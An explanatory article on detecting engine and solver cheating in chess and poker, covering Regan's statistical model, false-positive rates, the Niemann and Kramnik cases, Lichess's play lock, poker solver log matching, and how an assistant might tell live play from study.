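In September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to the nineteen-year-old American Hans Niemann at a tournament in St. Louis and withdrew the next day. He later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than he admitted. Niemann had admitted to cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person. Chess.com then reported that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money, according to Front Office Sports' *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated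 in Over 100 Games*. Chess.com offered no concrete evidence that he had cheated in person.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, and the two sides settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann return, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game, which had made engine cheating front-page news. In December FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

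### Regan's method

Regan's method starts by predicting how often an honest player would choose the engine's move. According to *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025), a player rated near 2100 should match Stockfish 16's first choice on about 50 percent of moves. The expected rate rises slowly with rating, from 39 percent at 1400, the level of a casual club player, to 61 percent at 2800, the level of a world champion. A raw match rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the expected rate for the player's rating.

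The next step is to count the matches in the player's real games and express the gap in standard deviations, which measure how much a result normally varies by chance. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the formula as

z = (M − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)),

where M is the number of matches and rᵢ is the predicted chance of a match in position i. Suppose a player rated 2100 faces 200 positions and picks the engine's first choice in 121 of them. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If her predicted chance is 0.5 in every position, she should match 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. Her z-score is 21 divided by 7.1, which is about 3.

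According to FIDE's regulations, Regan's model measures how often a player's moves match the engine's first choice, how often they match a move the engine rates as equal to its best, and how much worse they are on average than the engine's best. The model combines these results into a single z-score. Regan's is the only method the regulations name as approved, although they allow for others.

The system has two stages, and confusing them can harm an honest player. The screening score is scaled like the number of heads in 100 coin flips, with an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so a score of 65 is three standard deviations high. With quick access to a server, officials can have scores for a whole tournament within an hour of the games finishing. The scores come from broad averages, and Regan says they are for deciding where to look, not for judging players.

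The full test takes hours of computing per game because it predicts the chance of each move in the positions the player faced. Suppose 60 of the 200 positions in the example had a nearly obvious best move, such as a recapture, which a 2100 player finds 95 percent of the time. In the other 140, she matches the engine 40 percent of the time. The expected number of matches is then 57 + 56 = 113, the standard deviation is about 6, and her z-score drops from 3 to 1.3. Regan reports that the full test most often finds that the positions were easier than usual, and that the new score often falls in the normal range even when the screening score was above 65.

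### How many flags are false

An honest player has only about one chance in 750 of getting a z-score of 3 or higher. The chance that a player with such a score is honest is a different figure, because it also depends on how many players cheat.

Suppose 10,000 honest players and 100 cheats are tested, and half of the cheats exceed three standard deviations. The test flags 50 cheats and about 14 honest players, so about a fifth of its flags (14 out of 64) are false positives. If there were only two cheats among the same 10,000 honest players, the same test would flag one cheat and about 14 honest players, and nearly all of its flags would be wrong.

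A stricter threshold sharply reduces the number of false positives, as the table shows. The counts assume that honest players' scores follow the bell curve exactly.

| Z-score | Honest players above it, per 10,000 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 62 | FIDE lets it support other evidence |
| 3.00 | 14 | Equivalent to a screening score of 65 |
| 4.25 | 0.1 | Enough for FIDE to presume cheating online |
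| 5.00 | 0.003 | Enough for FIDE to presume cheating over the board |

FIDE demands more statistical evidence of cheating in person than online because a smaller share of players cheat in person. Regan estimates that share at about one in 10,000, or perhaps one in 5,000, compared with nearly 2 percent online. A pool of 100,000 online players would then include about 2,000 cheats. If half of them exceed the online threshold of 4.25, there would be about 1,000 cheats and one honest player above it, which agrees with the odds of 1,000 to 1 that FIDE gives. In person, a pool of 3.5 million players would include only 350 cheats, based on the estimate of one in 10,000. About one honest player in that pool would exceed a threshold of 5, so if half of the cheats also exceed it, the odds are about 175 to 1. If the online threshold were used instead, about 37 honest players would exceed it along with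 the same 175 cheats.

Assuming that half of cheaters exceed such high thresholds is generous. If only a tenth did, the odds over the board would fall to 35 to 1.

FIDE events with prizes produce nearly 100,000 player performances a year, so chance alone should give about three screening scores above 70, which is four standard deviations above the mean. In 2023 Regan's screening gave a score of 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who had earned only four points from nine games. Someone who saw that score without knowing how many other players Regan had checked might have taken it as proof of cheating.

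### Preparation and subtle help

Memorised engine moves look just like moves taken from an engine during the game. To limit this problem, Regan's screening normally counts only moves 9 to 60. The club player who prepared 4.d4 against the Two Knights Defence had learned her line as far as 8.Nc3, so the screening would skip all of it.

A professional's preparation can run well past move 9. Suppose he plays nine games with 30 counted moves in each, 270 in all, and would normally match the engine on 55 percent of them. If the first eight counted moves of every game come from memory and all match, he gets about 32 more matches than expected. The standard deviation is about 8 matches, so his preparation alone could raise his score by about four standard deviations. This is an extreme case, since few players stay in their preparation in every game, and a memorised move is not always the engine's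 first choice at the settings used for the test. But an analyst should still find out where a player's preparation ended before reading much into a high score. Regan's software lets analysts change the range of moves partly for this reason.

The z-score can also miss a cheat whose games look ordinary. It measures an excess of good moves across a whole set of games, so it works best against players who get a lot of help. Rare, selective help adds little to the total and can stay within normal variation. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would mean accusing many more honest players.

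Turk and Polson propose a test that uses the order of events within a game, which the total leaves out. It follows how a player's accuracy changes as positions become harder or easier. It also updates its evidence after each game, like a bet against the player's honesty that starts with one unit of money. An ordinary game shrinks the stake a little, and a suspicious game multiplies it. The odds are set so that if the player is honest, the stake has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 units. In one simulated match with heavy engine help, two games each multiplied the stake by almost 18, and it passed 100 units after the tenth game.

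The table gives the results for simulated matches of up to 60 games, with 400 matches in each row.

| Amount of engine help | Matches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Subtle | 0.8% |
| Mild | 2.5% |
| Moderate | 46% |
| Blatant | 98% |

The test produced no false positives in 400 matches, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent. When the simulated honest player was as accurate as Carlsen, the test flagged about one match in 300. That is reassuring, since a detector that mistook great play for cheating would be useless at the top level. But all the players were computer-generated, and the simulation assumed that engine help leaves the pattern the test looks for. Real players tire, gamble when they are losing and run short of time, so the error rates could be quite different in practice.

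Turk and Polson also say that their test needs no correction as a federation monitors more players. This seems too strong, because the 1 percent limit applies to each honest player separately. A federation that monitored 10,000 honest players could expect up to 100 false flags. It would need a threshold much higher than 100 units, which would delay detecting real cheats.

### In the hall and on camera

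Arbiters use physical checks to look for a device or an accomplice, and these checks don't depend on how well anyone played. At major events, they scan players with metal detectors and sometimes search for radio signals. Refusing a search or scan is itself a violation of FIDE's rules. Forbidden items can include watches, pens, wallets and smart glasses.

Many organisers also delay the public broadcast of moves. The tournament in St. Louis introduced a 15-minute delay after Carlsen withdrew. An accomplice outside the hall needs the current position to help, but a delayed broadcast shows him an old one. If each player spends about two and a half minutes on a move, he sees the position three moves per side late. Honest spectators also have to watch late. A delay doesn't stop a player from using a phone or getting help from someone in the hall who can see the board.

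Online events have to bring some of this supervision into the player's home. FIDE can require a camera, a microphone and a shared screen, and it can penalise a player who turns them off. It does not treat a lost connection alone as cheating, which is sensible because connections often fail by accident. According to its *Fair Play Update* (2025) for August, Chess.com was preparing to use its own monitoring software, Proctor, in its weekly Titled Tuesday tournament and other prize events from September 2025. More than 500 players with chess titles had already played under Proctor and video supervision by spring 2025.

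Platforms can also study behaviour that an arbiter in a hall would struggle to record, such as the exact time a player takes over each move. A strange pattern warrants a closer look, but it may have a harmless cause, such as a slow connection or a crying baby. A few training tools could add to these records through log matching, which compares a user's queries with the times of their games.

### A platform that closes 100,000 accounts a month

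Chess.com polices far more games than any federation could. From January to March 2025, it analysed about 20 million games a day and closed about 314,000 accounts for fair-play violations, including 34 belonging to titled players, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. Monthly closures have since been higher. Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* (2026) for January reports 152,000 closures, or 0.52 percent of active users, and its *Fair Play Update* (2026) for March reports 130,000, including 18 titled players' accounts.

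A staff of thirty could not investigate so many people one by one. According to *Titled Review Process Explained*, software automatically closes about 90 percent of the accounts when they meet set conditions, while titled players go through a separate review. *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month* reports that nearly 40 percent of the closed accounts are at most two weeks old. Many of these probably mattered little to their owners, and some may belong to cheats returning after an earlier closure, so the totals can't be read as a number of people.

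Reports from opponents are weak evidence of cheating, partly because a player who has just lost to a brilliant attack isn't impartial. Players filed more than 1.2 million reports in January 2026, about eight for each account closed. Several people may report the same cheat, so this doesn't mean that seven in eight reports were wrong.

In the first quarter of 2025, Chess.com reviewed about 28,000 appeals against account closures and granted 0.2 percent, or about 56, which is one for every 5,600 closures. Chess.com might be making very few mistakes, since many guilty players presumably appeal too. But the company judges the appeals itself and doesn't publish an outside audit, and most people whose accounts are closed don't appeal. The published figures can't rule out that 1 percent of closures were wrong, which would mean that more than 3,000 honest players lost their accounts that quarter.

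Even an excellent test makes mistakes on this scale. The January figures imply about 29 million active users. If Chess.com applied a test with FIDE's online threshold once to each of them, about 300 honest users would fail by chance every month. (Chess.com doesn't publish its own thresholds, which might help cheats stay under them.)

A wrongful closure harms a professional far more than most users, who lose only an account and a rating. Chess.com used to handle most closures of titled players privately, but it now publicly marks the accounts of those it finds cheating in prize events, or in casual games on a second-chance account. Korley's *Fair Play Titled Player Closure Process* explains that the growth of online prize events raised the stakes. To get a second-chance account, a player must acknowledge the violation in writing, and a further violation can lead to a lifetime ban under the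 *Fair Play Policy*. This gives guilty players a way back but puts innocent ones in a bad position, because a false confession may be the quickest way to return to work.

### From complaint to sanction

FIDE has separate bodies investigate and judge cheating cases. Its Fair Play Commission can appoint a panel of up to three members, who examine physical evidence, witness reports and statistics and may ask a grandmaster for an opinion. Unless the panel unanimously dismisses the case, the commission votes on whether to send it to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission, which decides on guilt and punishment. The investigation stays confidential until it ends. FIDE generally has five years to act, but only one year after an online event.

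The standard of proof is "comfortable satisfaction", a term from sports law. FIDE (2018) defined it as more than a balance of probabilities but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard in criminal courts. The current regulations treat a confidence of 99 to 99.9 percent as meeting it in chess, so the statistical thresholds are demanding even though the legal standard is lower than a criminal court's.

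If FIDE brings a case against a player whose score is above the threshold, the player has to rebut the presumption of cheating. An honest player might produce dated files of her opening preparation, explain her moves or show that her positions were unusually easy, but it is still difficult to prove that she did not cheat. The rule is defensible only because very few honest players should reach the threshold. That expectation depends on the model being accurate at extreme scores, where there are few honest games to check it against.

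When the statistics are insufficient, FIDE may still find a suspected violation in online play if there is video evidence or expert opinion. In two earlier convictions, however, FIDE's ethics commission said that Regan's statistical model was decisive and that the commission might not have reached the necessary certainty without it.

Sanctions vary considerably. Rausis received a six-year ban. The grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko received a three-year worldwide ban, with one year suspended, and initially kept his title, according to the appeal documents published by Chessdom. The Fair Play Commission was dissatisfied with that sanction and also appealed.

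### Kramnik's accusations

The same regulations also penalize unfounded accusations. A complaint based only on the assumption that someone is playing above their rating counts as manifestly unfounded, and the complainant can receive a warning. Spreading such a claim on social media makes the offense more serious. A player who suspects an opponent may tell an arbiter privately.

Vladimir Kramnik, who was accused of cheating in 2006, later became the best-known accuser of other players. From 2023 he published statistics about players in Titled Tuesday, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays", and often invited readers to draw their own conclusions. His targets included Hikaru Nakamura, the Czech grandmaster David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky, a popular American grandmaster and commentator. All three denied cheating. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29, and FIDE's management filed a formal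 complaint against Kramnik the following month.

FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) summarises outside experts' analyses of the figures. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and academic, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were consistent with normal variation.

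People misjudge winning streaks partly because strong players play so many games online. Suppose a grandmaster has a 90 percent chance of winning each game against weaker opponents. His chance of winning the next 45 in a row is 0.9⁴⁵, or less than 1 percent. But over 10,000 games he should have about nine separate streaks of at least that length, so the small probability is irrelevant to a streak that someone picks out afterwards. Kramnik objected that the experts had misdescribed his method, since he studied "overperforming streaks" and not just winning ones. But anyone who searches through enough games will also find players who performed above expectation for a while by chance.

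The accusations did serious damage. Navara reported panic attacks, trouble sleeping, suicidal thoughts and a loss of 68 rating points in rapid chess. Friends of Naroditsky said that he became obsessed with proving his innocence. The Fair Play Commission mentioned Naroditsky's death for context without suggesting that Kramnik had caused it, and Kramnik denies any link. He also says that he never accused anyone, that his statistics were requests for investigation and that he was himself insulted.

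In July 2026 a three-member chamber unanimously found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing in his duty as a role model. A majority also found that he had made reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations. It held that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results can amount to an accusation even without the word "cheat", and noted that Kramnik could have used FIDE's confidential procedure. The chamber banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered twelve months of unpaid service to chess. The Fair Play Commission had asked for four years and a fine of €25,000.

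The chamber did not decide whether Kramnik's system works. He had not fully disclosed it, so the experts could examine only fragments, and the chamber gave him the benefit of the doubt. Punishing him for relying on the system was still consistent with this, because someone who names a suspect in public needs adequate grounds beforehand. A method that nobody has been able to check doesn't provide them, even if it later turns out to be sound.

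The chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on several charges. He argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation, and that Kramnik had acceptable grounds for suspicion because other leading players had voiced similar worries about Titled Tuesday. The first argument has some force, since treating every published anomaly as an accusation would make it difficult to discuss cheating openly. The second is weaker, because doubts about a tournament as a whole are not evidence against a particular player in it, and a rumour is no better supported when a famous player repeats it.

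Chess.com's report on Niemann published data about him at length, which also casts doubt on the chamber's own argument that nobody responsible for other detection systems publishes data about named individuals. A stronger basis for distinguishing his case is that he had already admitted some online cheating and Chess.com had records of his play on its own site. Chess.com's decision to publish is still open to criticism.

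The Indian Express' *Vladimir Kramnik banned for 2 years* reports that Kramnik called the verdict unlawful and predicted that it would be overturned. He appealed within FIDE on 9 July and to the Court of Arbitration for Sport a week later, according to Sport Mail's *CAS зарегистрировал апелляцию Крамника на решение FIDE о дисквалификации*. The court has set a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). Kramnik also told Kommersant, in *Владимир Крамник потребовал от FIDE наказать шахматных хамов*, that he has filed a civil complaint against FIDE in Lausanne.

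### Why several kinds of evidence matter

Strong play is poor evidence of cheating because strong players regularly produce it and weaker players sometimes do. It becomes useful when combined with a different kind of evidence. Suppose that one player in 10,000 cheats over the board, and that half of all cheaters have a z-score above 2.50. About 0.6 percent of honest players also score that high, so a player with such a score is more than 99 percent likely to be honest.

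Suppose arbiters also find a phone hidden in a toilet and can connect it to her, and that they would find such evidence against half of all cheats and one honest player in 10,000. The phone alone would put the chance that she cheated at about one in three. Combined with the z-score, it raises that chance to about 98 percent, slightly below the 99 percent that FIDE associates with comfortable satisfaction. Messages from an accomplice or an analysis of the phone could settle the question either way.

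The sum is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that an honest player with a high z-score is no more likely than other honest players to have a hidden phone. A grandmaster's opinion that a player's moves looked inhuman would add much less evidence than the phone, because he is judging the same moves that produced the z-score. If he has already heard about the score, his opinion may add nothing.

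## How training tools stop working during play

An arbiter who suspects a chess player of using an engine usually has to infer it from the player's moves, but a company that provides an engine can record which positions a user asked about and when, or block access during a game. Training tools use both approaches. A play lock makes a tool refuse or limit help while its user is in live play. Log matching compares the times and contents of a user's queries with the record of that user's games.

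The choice between a lock and log matching depends largely on who runs the game. Lichess provides both the game and the engine, so it can detect immediately that a user is playing. A poker site and the maker of its players' study software are usually separate businesses, so one can see who is playing and the other who is using the software. That is probably why the clearest example of a lock comes from chess and the clearest example of log matching comes from poker.

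### The lock on Lichess

Lichess has an analysis board, a page for setting up any position and turning on Stockfish. The fullest account of what happens to it during play is *Cheating - how Lichess works and what users should think about it*, a blog post by a user who is not on staff. When someone starts a new game, Lichess turns off the engine in all analysis tabs. If the player returns to one and analyses the game's current position with the engine on, Lichess ends the game with the message "Cheat detected" and the player loses.

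A user in the forum thread *cheat detected?!* says the message also appears if a player is playing the site's own Stockfish opponent in another tab and reaches the same position there. Without this check, a player could copy her human opponent's moves into the game against Stockfish and use its replies as her own. The same user says that nothing else triggers the message, not even good moves, regular move times or switching to an email tab. The message therefore doesn't depend on how well she plays, and a player who has blundered all game can still lose this way.

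A player loses only the game for a first offence. According to the blog post, people sometimes trigger the lock innocently, for example during coaching, but repeated offences will almost certainly lead to an automatic mark on the account.

Players still have some help in correspondence games. Each game has its own analysis board, where the player can consult the opening explorer, try out moves and enter replies in advance. The board should have no engine.

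Chess.com does not seem to have published a comparable description of what its software switches off during play. It bans engines in games between people, but a site can have that rule without switching off its own engine tools.

### When study and a slow game overlap

A lock barely inconveniences an honest player in a ten-minute game, since she can study when it is over. But in a correspondence game with ten days for each move, a lock could keep her from studying for 800 days if the game lasted 40 moves and both players used all their time.

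Suppose the club player who prepared 4.d4 against the Two Knights Defence is also playing a slow game against a friend on Lichess, and it has just reached 8...Qa5. On Tuesday she opens her file for the weekend's tournament and turns on the engine to find White's best move in the same position. Lichess could end the game with her friend because she is running an engine on its current position, even though she isn't thinking about that game.

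Players report losing games in much this way. In the thread *Analysis board "cheat detected"*, a user describes adding lines to a collection of openings when a correspondence game against a friend ended at move 11. He had started analysing that opening several days before the game began and could not have known that his friend would choose one of its variations. In *Why did this happen?*, a user told an International Master (the title below grandmaster), "Either you play or you prepare." The master answered that his normal preparation for an over-the-board tournament had overlapped with his correspondence game. The advice is reasonable for a game that lasts an afternoon, but few serious players could stop preparing during one that lasts two years.

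Quick games can also overlap with study. A user in *Bug/flaw in the cheat detection* requested computer analysis of two finished games in other tabs, planning to read it later, and immediately started a rematch with the same opening. Lichess ended the new game at move 8.

These are the players' own accounts, and a cheat would have reason to tell a similar story. The last account also fits poorly with the blog post, which says a forgotten background tab does not trigger the lock unless the player returns to it. Either he went back to the tab or the site behaved differently at the time. Still, the story about the friend is easy to believe, because someone who wanted to cheat in a casual correspondence game could do it more safely almost anywhere else.

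It is hard to decide which positions to lock. Locking only the current position seldom catches an honest player, but a cheat can still look up positions one move ahead, which are nearly as useful. If the tool locked every position that could still arise, the club player would lose access to most of his or her opening file until the game ended. Lichess apparently locks little more than the current position. It may also ignore the first few moves, since the forfeits above came at moves 8 and 11. That would make sense because thousands of games share the same early positions.

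One user in the thread about the friend suggested turning the engine off by default for anyone with a game in progress, and showing a warning that names the game the player would forfeit by turning it on. Another objected that cheats would get round any prompt. That is true, but they can get round the present lock just as easily, so replacing it with a warning would lose very little protection. The warning would save honest players' games and might stop a tempted player before she cheated. If she ignored it, Lichess could still end the game, and would have much better evidence that she turned the engine on deliberately.

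### Reports of an engine left visible

A lock can also fail by leaving the engine on. In *BUG: Engine remains active/accessible in the Correspondence analysis board*, a thread probably from around September 2025, a user reports turning on Stockfish in the general analysis board and then opening the board attached to a correspondence game, where the engine was still running and its evaluation bar was visible. The user could not find a way to turn it off, and then lost the game for cheating.

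The problem also occurred without Lichess Tools, a browser extension this user had installed that adds features to the site. At least four other people reported the same problem, and two of them did not use the extension. Another switched it off, logged out, cleared the browser's cache and restarted the browser, but the engine was still there. Turning off the engine in the general analysis board first solved the problem.

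Later posts in the thread are less convincing. One user took menu options such as "Best move arrow" as a sign that the fault remained, but another replied that those options do not turn on the engine inside the game. The reports make it likely that the fault was real for some users for a while. They come from users, not Lichess, and don't establish the fault's cause or how many people it affected.

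Chessigma's *Is using chess AI cheating*, a blog post from a chess software company, points out that even an evaluation without a suggested move counts as assistance, because it tells the player whether she is winning when she has not worked that out herself. If the reports are right, an honest player could therefore have received forbidden help by accident and forfeited the game because of it. An automatic penalty is fair only if the lock works reliably, or if the site first checks that the player turned on the engine herself after the game began.

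### What a poker solver works out

Log matching is best developed in poker. In no-limit hold'em, the most popular form of the game, each player has two private cards, and everyone shares up to five cards on the table. The dealer reveals three of these together (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river), and players bet at each stage.

A solver is a program that computes a near-optimal strategy for a given situation. According to Solver Scout's *Best GTO Solvers in 2026*, the user enters the shared cards, the players' positions and chips, the bet sizes to consider, and each player's range, the set of private hands that player might hold before the flop. The solver returns how often to bet, check, call or raise with each hand. Players call this strategy "game theory optimal", or GTO.

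A simple case shows why the answer is a frequency. Suppose there is $100 in the pot on the river, and a player bets another $100 with either an unbeatable hand or a bluff. Her opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even if she is bluffing one time in three. He should always call if she bluffs more often than that, and always fold if she bluffs less often. If she bets one bluff for every two unbeatable hands, he can't exploit her. He should call half the time so that her bluffs, which risk $100 to win $100, also break even.

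Real situations involve hundreds of possible hands and several rounds of betting. A typical solver starts with rough strategies for both sides and repeatedly shifts each toward whatever would have done better against the other, until neither side can gain much by changing. Nobody can memorise all the results, so looking them up during a hand is valuable. Card Player's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) explains that solving an unusual situation used to take hours of computing, but that newer tools such as GTO Wizard AI, released in mid-2023, let players customise the details without the wait. This speed helps students, but it also makes it practical to cheat during a hand.

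### Matching look-ups with hands

GTO Wizard, the company behind that tool, released its Fair Play Check in September 2023, according to Card Player's *New World Series Of Poker Ownership Could Ban Online Cheats From Live Play*. An ordinary player who suspects an opponent of cheating can enter the board (the shared cards) and learn whether anyone solved it with GTO Wizard around the time of the hand. PokerNews, in *GGPoker Partners with GTO Wizard to Crack Down on Poker Cheaters*, calls the period "a set time frame", but neither report gives its length.

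Poker sites have hand histories, which record what players did in each hand. The UK Gambling Commission's standard on cheating, *RTS 11 limiting collusion and cheating*, covers records of play down to the individual bet or action. Card Player reports that platforms now compare solver queries with these hand histories to distinguish real-time assistance from later review.

The strength of a match depends on how often one would happen by chance. There are 22,100 possible flops, but many of them differ only in their suits. The king of spades, eight of diamonds and three of clubs plays exactly like the king of hearts, eight of clubs and three of spades. Grouping such flops leaves 1,755 strategic types. If type i contains nᵢ flops, the chance that two random flops are of the same type is

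Σ(nᵢ / 22,100)² = 338,000 / 488,410,000 = 1 / 1,445.

Suppose a player looks up 40 random flops during a session at one table, and an analyst compares each with the board in play at that moment. The expected number of chance matches is 40 / 1,445, or about 0.03. If the analyst finds ten, coincidence is not a believable explanation.

A single match is much weaker evidence, for the same reason that a high z-score is weak evidence when a federation tests thousands of players. If 100,000 honest players each had a session like this one, about 2,700 would have at least one chance match, about 38 would have two or more, and probably none would have three.

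This calculation depends mostly on timestamps. If the player saw 200 flops in the session and the analyst knew which boards she looked up but not when, he would have 40 × 200 = 8,000 pairs to compare and would expect between five and six matches by chance alone.

Popular study boards cause more trouble when the check covers every customer at once. A positive answer then shows only that some customer looked up the board, and that person may have no connection with the opponent. If a company's users together looked up 5,000 random flops in the relevant ten minutes, between three and four would match a typical flop by chance. If a new training video led users to study one particular flop, and it made up 2 percent of look-ups, about a hundred would match it. Asking about a hand that reached the river is much more informative, because a chance match on all five cards is over a thousand times rarer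 than a match on the flop.

The other weakness is that honest look-ups often aren't random. Many players review a hand as soon as it ends, while they still remember what they were thinking. Their look-ups match boards they played, so the 0.03 figure does not apply to them. The table shows an invented hand in which two players, Ann and Ben, both look up the flop.

| Time | Poker site's record | Solver company's record |
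|---|---|---|
| 8:14:02 | Flop appears | |
| 8:14:10 | | Ann looks up the flop |
| 8:14:24 | Ann bets | |
| 8:15:05 | Hand ends | |
| 8:16:30 | | Ben looks up the flop |

Ann asked for advice while she had a decision to make, and Ben asked after the hand was over. A record that showed only the date, or even the time to the nearest five minutes, would make them look the same. The two companies' clocks also have to agree. If the solver company's clock ran 90 seconds slow, Ben's look-up would seem to fall five seconds before the end of the hand. An analyst can reduce the risk of such an error by studying many hands, since a cheat's look-ups should repeatedly fall after a card appears and before the player next acts.

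If Ben is still at the table, he may learn something at 8:16 that helps him at 8:20. A poker site therefore has to decide whether its ban covers only the hand in progress or the whole session, and tell players.

### The 31 GGPoker accounts

In early 2025 the poker site GGPoker announced that it had blocked 31 accounts after consulting GTO Wizard, which makes a poker solver. PokerNews reports that the two companies had identified players using the solver suspiciously during live play. GGPoker said that "Poker should be individual vs. individual, not individual vs. machine".

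The penalty may extend beyond the site, because GGPoker's owner had recently bought the World Series of Poker, the best-known series of live tournaments. Fedor Holz, a professional who represents GGPoker, said the plan was to keep the blocked players out of the series. World Series officials declined to comment to Card Player.

Neither company seems to have published a later total, the number of matches it took to block an account, or the result of any appeals, so outsiders can't estimate how many of the 31 were false positives. The small number also doesn't show that real-time assistance is rare, because it includes only people who used this solver on this site in a way that let the companies connect the two accounts.

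### A solver advertised for live use

GTO Wizard helps poker sites find players who use its product during a hand. A smaller company, GTO Hero, advertised its own software for that use. The software follows video of an online poker game, either a recording or the user's shared screen, and displays the solver's recommendation.

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled on a paid Reddit ad for the poker software GTO Hero that a complainant saw in January 2025. The text promoted "Real Time Assistance" and ended "Adapt or Get Crushed!" In the video, the software appeared to run during a real-money game while a voiceover promised that it "tells you what to do" and that making money from poker had never been so easy. The ad linked to a page with a notice in small type that using GTO Hero during live play was against the company's terms of service.

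GTO Hero argued that consulting a solver during play was not cheating, because it involved no deception or unfair advantage, and that bans were the policies of particular sites, not rules of poker. It also said that most of the video showed an uploaded recording, and that people could use the software live on sites that allowed it, in games without money or against a computer.

The ASA accepted that the software had legitimate uses, including finding mistakes in recordings of past games. But it found that viewers would take the advertisement to mean they could generally use the software in live games for money, although some sites would ban them and confiscate their funds for doing so. The warning did not help because it contradicted that impression. The ASA ruled the advertisement misleading and told the company not to show it again in that form.

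GTO Hero is partly right about site policy, because whether help is unfair depends on what the players have agreed to. But its claim that live use gives no unfair advantage is hard to reconcile with an advertisement that offered to help users outplay their opponents. The ruling covers only the advertisement, so the company could still sell the software.

A tool like this could easily lock its advice until the hand ends. To give advice at the right moment, it must already detect the cards on the screen and when it is the user's turn, and it could use the same information to time the lock. A student would lose almost nothing by the delay. A ban that appears in the small print but that the software does not enforce looks more like protection for the company than an attempt to prevent cheating.

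### Private engines and private logs

A lock or log covers only the tool it is built into. Stockfish is free, and a copy on a player's phone has no connection to the site where she is playing. In 2020 the former housemates of a German poker professional alleged that he ran solvers on one computer while he played on another, according to Card Player. If a solver runs entirely on the player's machine, no company has a log to compare, so a clean result from GTO Wizard doesn't prove that a player didn't cheat. A lock or log may still stop people who would cheat only if it were easy.

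A game company with enough influence over toolmakers can limit what their tools do, as Riot does by restricting what overlays may show during a match. A poker site has no such influence over a program that only reads a shared screen. Even a cooperative solver company can't lock its tool during play unless the site tells it, in real time, who is sitting at a table. Log matching requires less data sharing, because the companies can compare a few hours of records after a suspicion arises. They still have to establish that two accounts belong to the same person, and a player can defeat the simplest method by registering each account with a different email address.

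Query logs should also have some privacy, because a list of everything a professional had looked up would show rivals which situations she finds difficult and how she plans to play them. A chess player's list would reveal the openings she has prepared. To limit the exposure, the poker site could send only the boards and times of suspicious hands, and the solver company could reply only with the matches for that player. The public version of the Fair Play Check reveals even less because its answer is about a board, not a person, but this also means a player can't use it to learn whether her opponent looked up the board.

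## How a general-purpose assistant can tell live play from study

Lichess can turn off its engine during a game because it runs both the engine and the game. A general-purpose assistant usually has no link to the contest and receives only what the user sends, which can be identical in study and live play. The club player could send the position after 8...Qa5 in the Two Knights Defence while preparing on Tuesday or during a tournament game on Saturday. A debater could send the same claim about data centres and electricity bills while researching or in her prep time during a round, and a quiz player could send the same clue about "dead capital" from a flashcard or a match.

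The assistant therefore has to judge from context whether the user is playing live. Several signs can suggest live play, but honest users show all of them too.

### Signals in a conversation

If a player writes that she is in a rated game with two minutes left, the assistant has little reason to doubt her. A claim to be only studying is much weaker evidence, because a cheat can make it too. A player who says her game is still in progress may not be cheating, because the correspondence chess federation's rules permit engines. Similarly, a debater who says she is in a round may be at a tournament that allows AI research. Some people also describe finished games in the present tense, as in "he takes my knight and I'm stuck".

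A single screenshot of a chess clock can't show that the clock is running. The user may have taken it during a game and saved it to ask about later, and many game viewers display the remaining times when a player steps through a finished game. Two screenshots are better evidence if the times match: if White's clock reads 4:12 in one and 3:55 in another that arrives 17 seconds later, it is almost certainly running. Even then, the user could be playing a timed game against a bot or watching somebody else's game.

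Positions that arrive one after another at about the speed of a game may also suggest live play. Suppose the club player sends the position after 8...Qa5 and the assistant suggests taking the knight on e4. Half a minute later she sends a position in which White has taken the knight and Black has moved a bishop to e6. A user reviewing a finished game could send positions just as quickly, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

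It is more revealing if her moves keep following the advice. In a finished game, she chose her moves before she asked. If the assistant takes its suggestions from an engine, her moves should match them only about as often as they usually match an engine's, which Regan puts at about 50 percent for a player rated 2100. At that rate, the chance of five matches in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, and the chance of ten is about 0.1 percent, though obvious recaptures make long runs somewhat more likely. In live play, nearly all her moves would match, because a cheat asks in order to play the suggested move. However, a student who tries out the assistant's line on an analysis board would also follow every suggestion.

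It is easy to misjudge from a game record whether a game is still being played. Chess programs save games in a text format called PGN, in which each game ends with the result, or with an asterisk if the game is unfinished or the result is unknown. A result such as "1-0" suggests that the user is reviewing a finished game, but a user could add one to a game still in progress. An asterisk is even weaker evidence of live play, since opening files usually end in one, and a player copying moves from her scoresheet may stop at the move she wants to ask about.

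A link to a finished game is better evidence, because an assistant with web access can open it and check that the position occurred there. A match at move 25 is good evidence of review because the position has probably never arisen in another game, but thousands of games may share a position at move 8, so a match that early is poor evidence.

A player whose clock is running needs a move and has little time to read an explanation, so a request for a move alone is consistent with live play. It is also consistent with much honest practice, including every press of the best-move button in Poulidis's experiment, and someone checking the answer to a puzzle may want only the move. A cheat who expects scrutiny can also ask for an explanation and ignore it.

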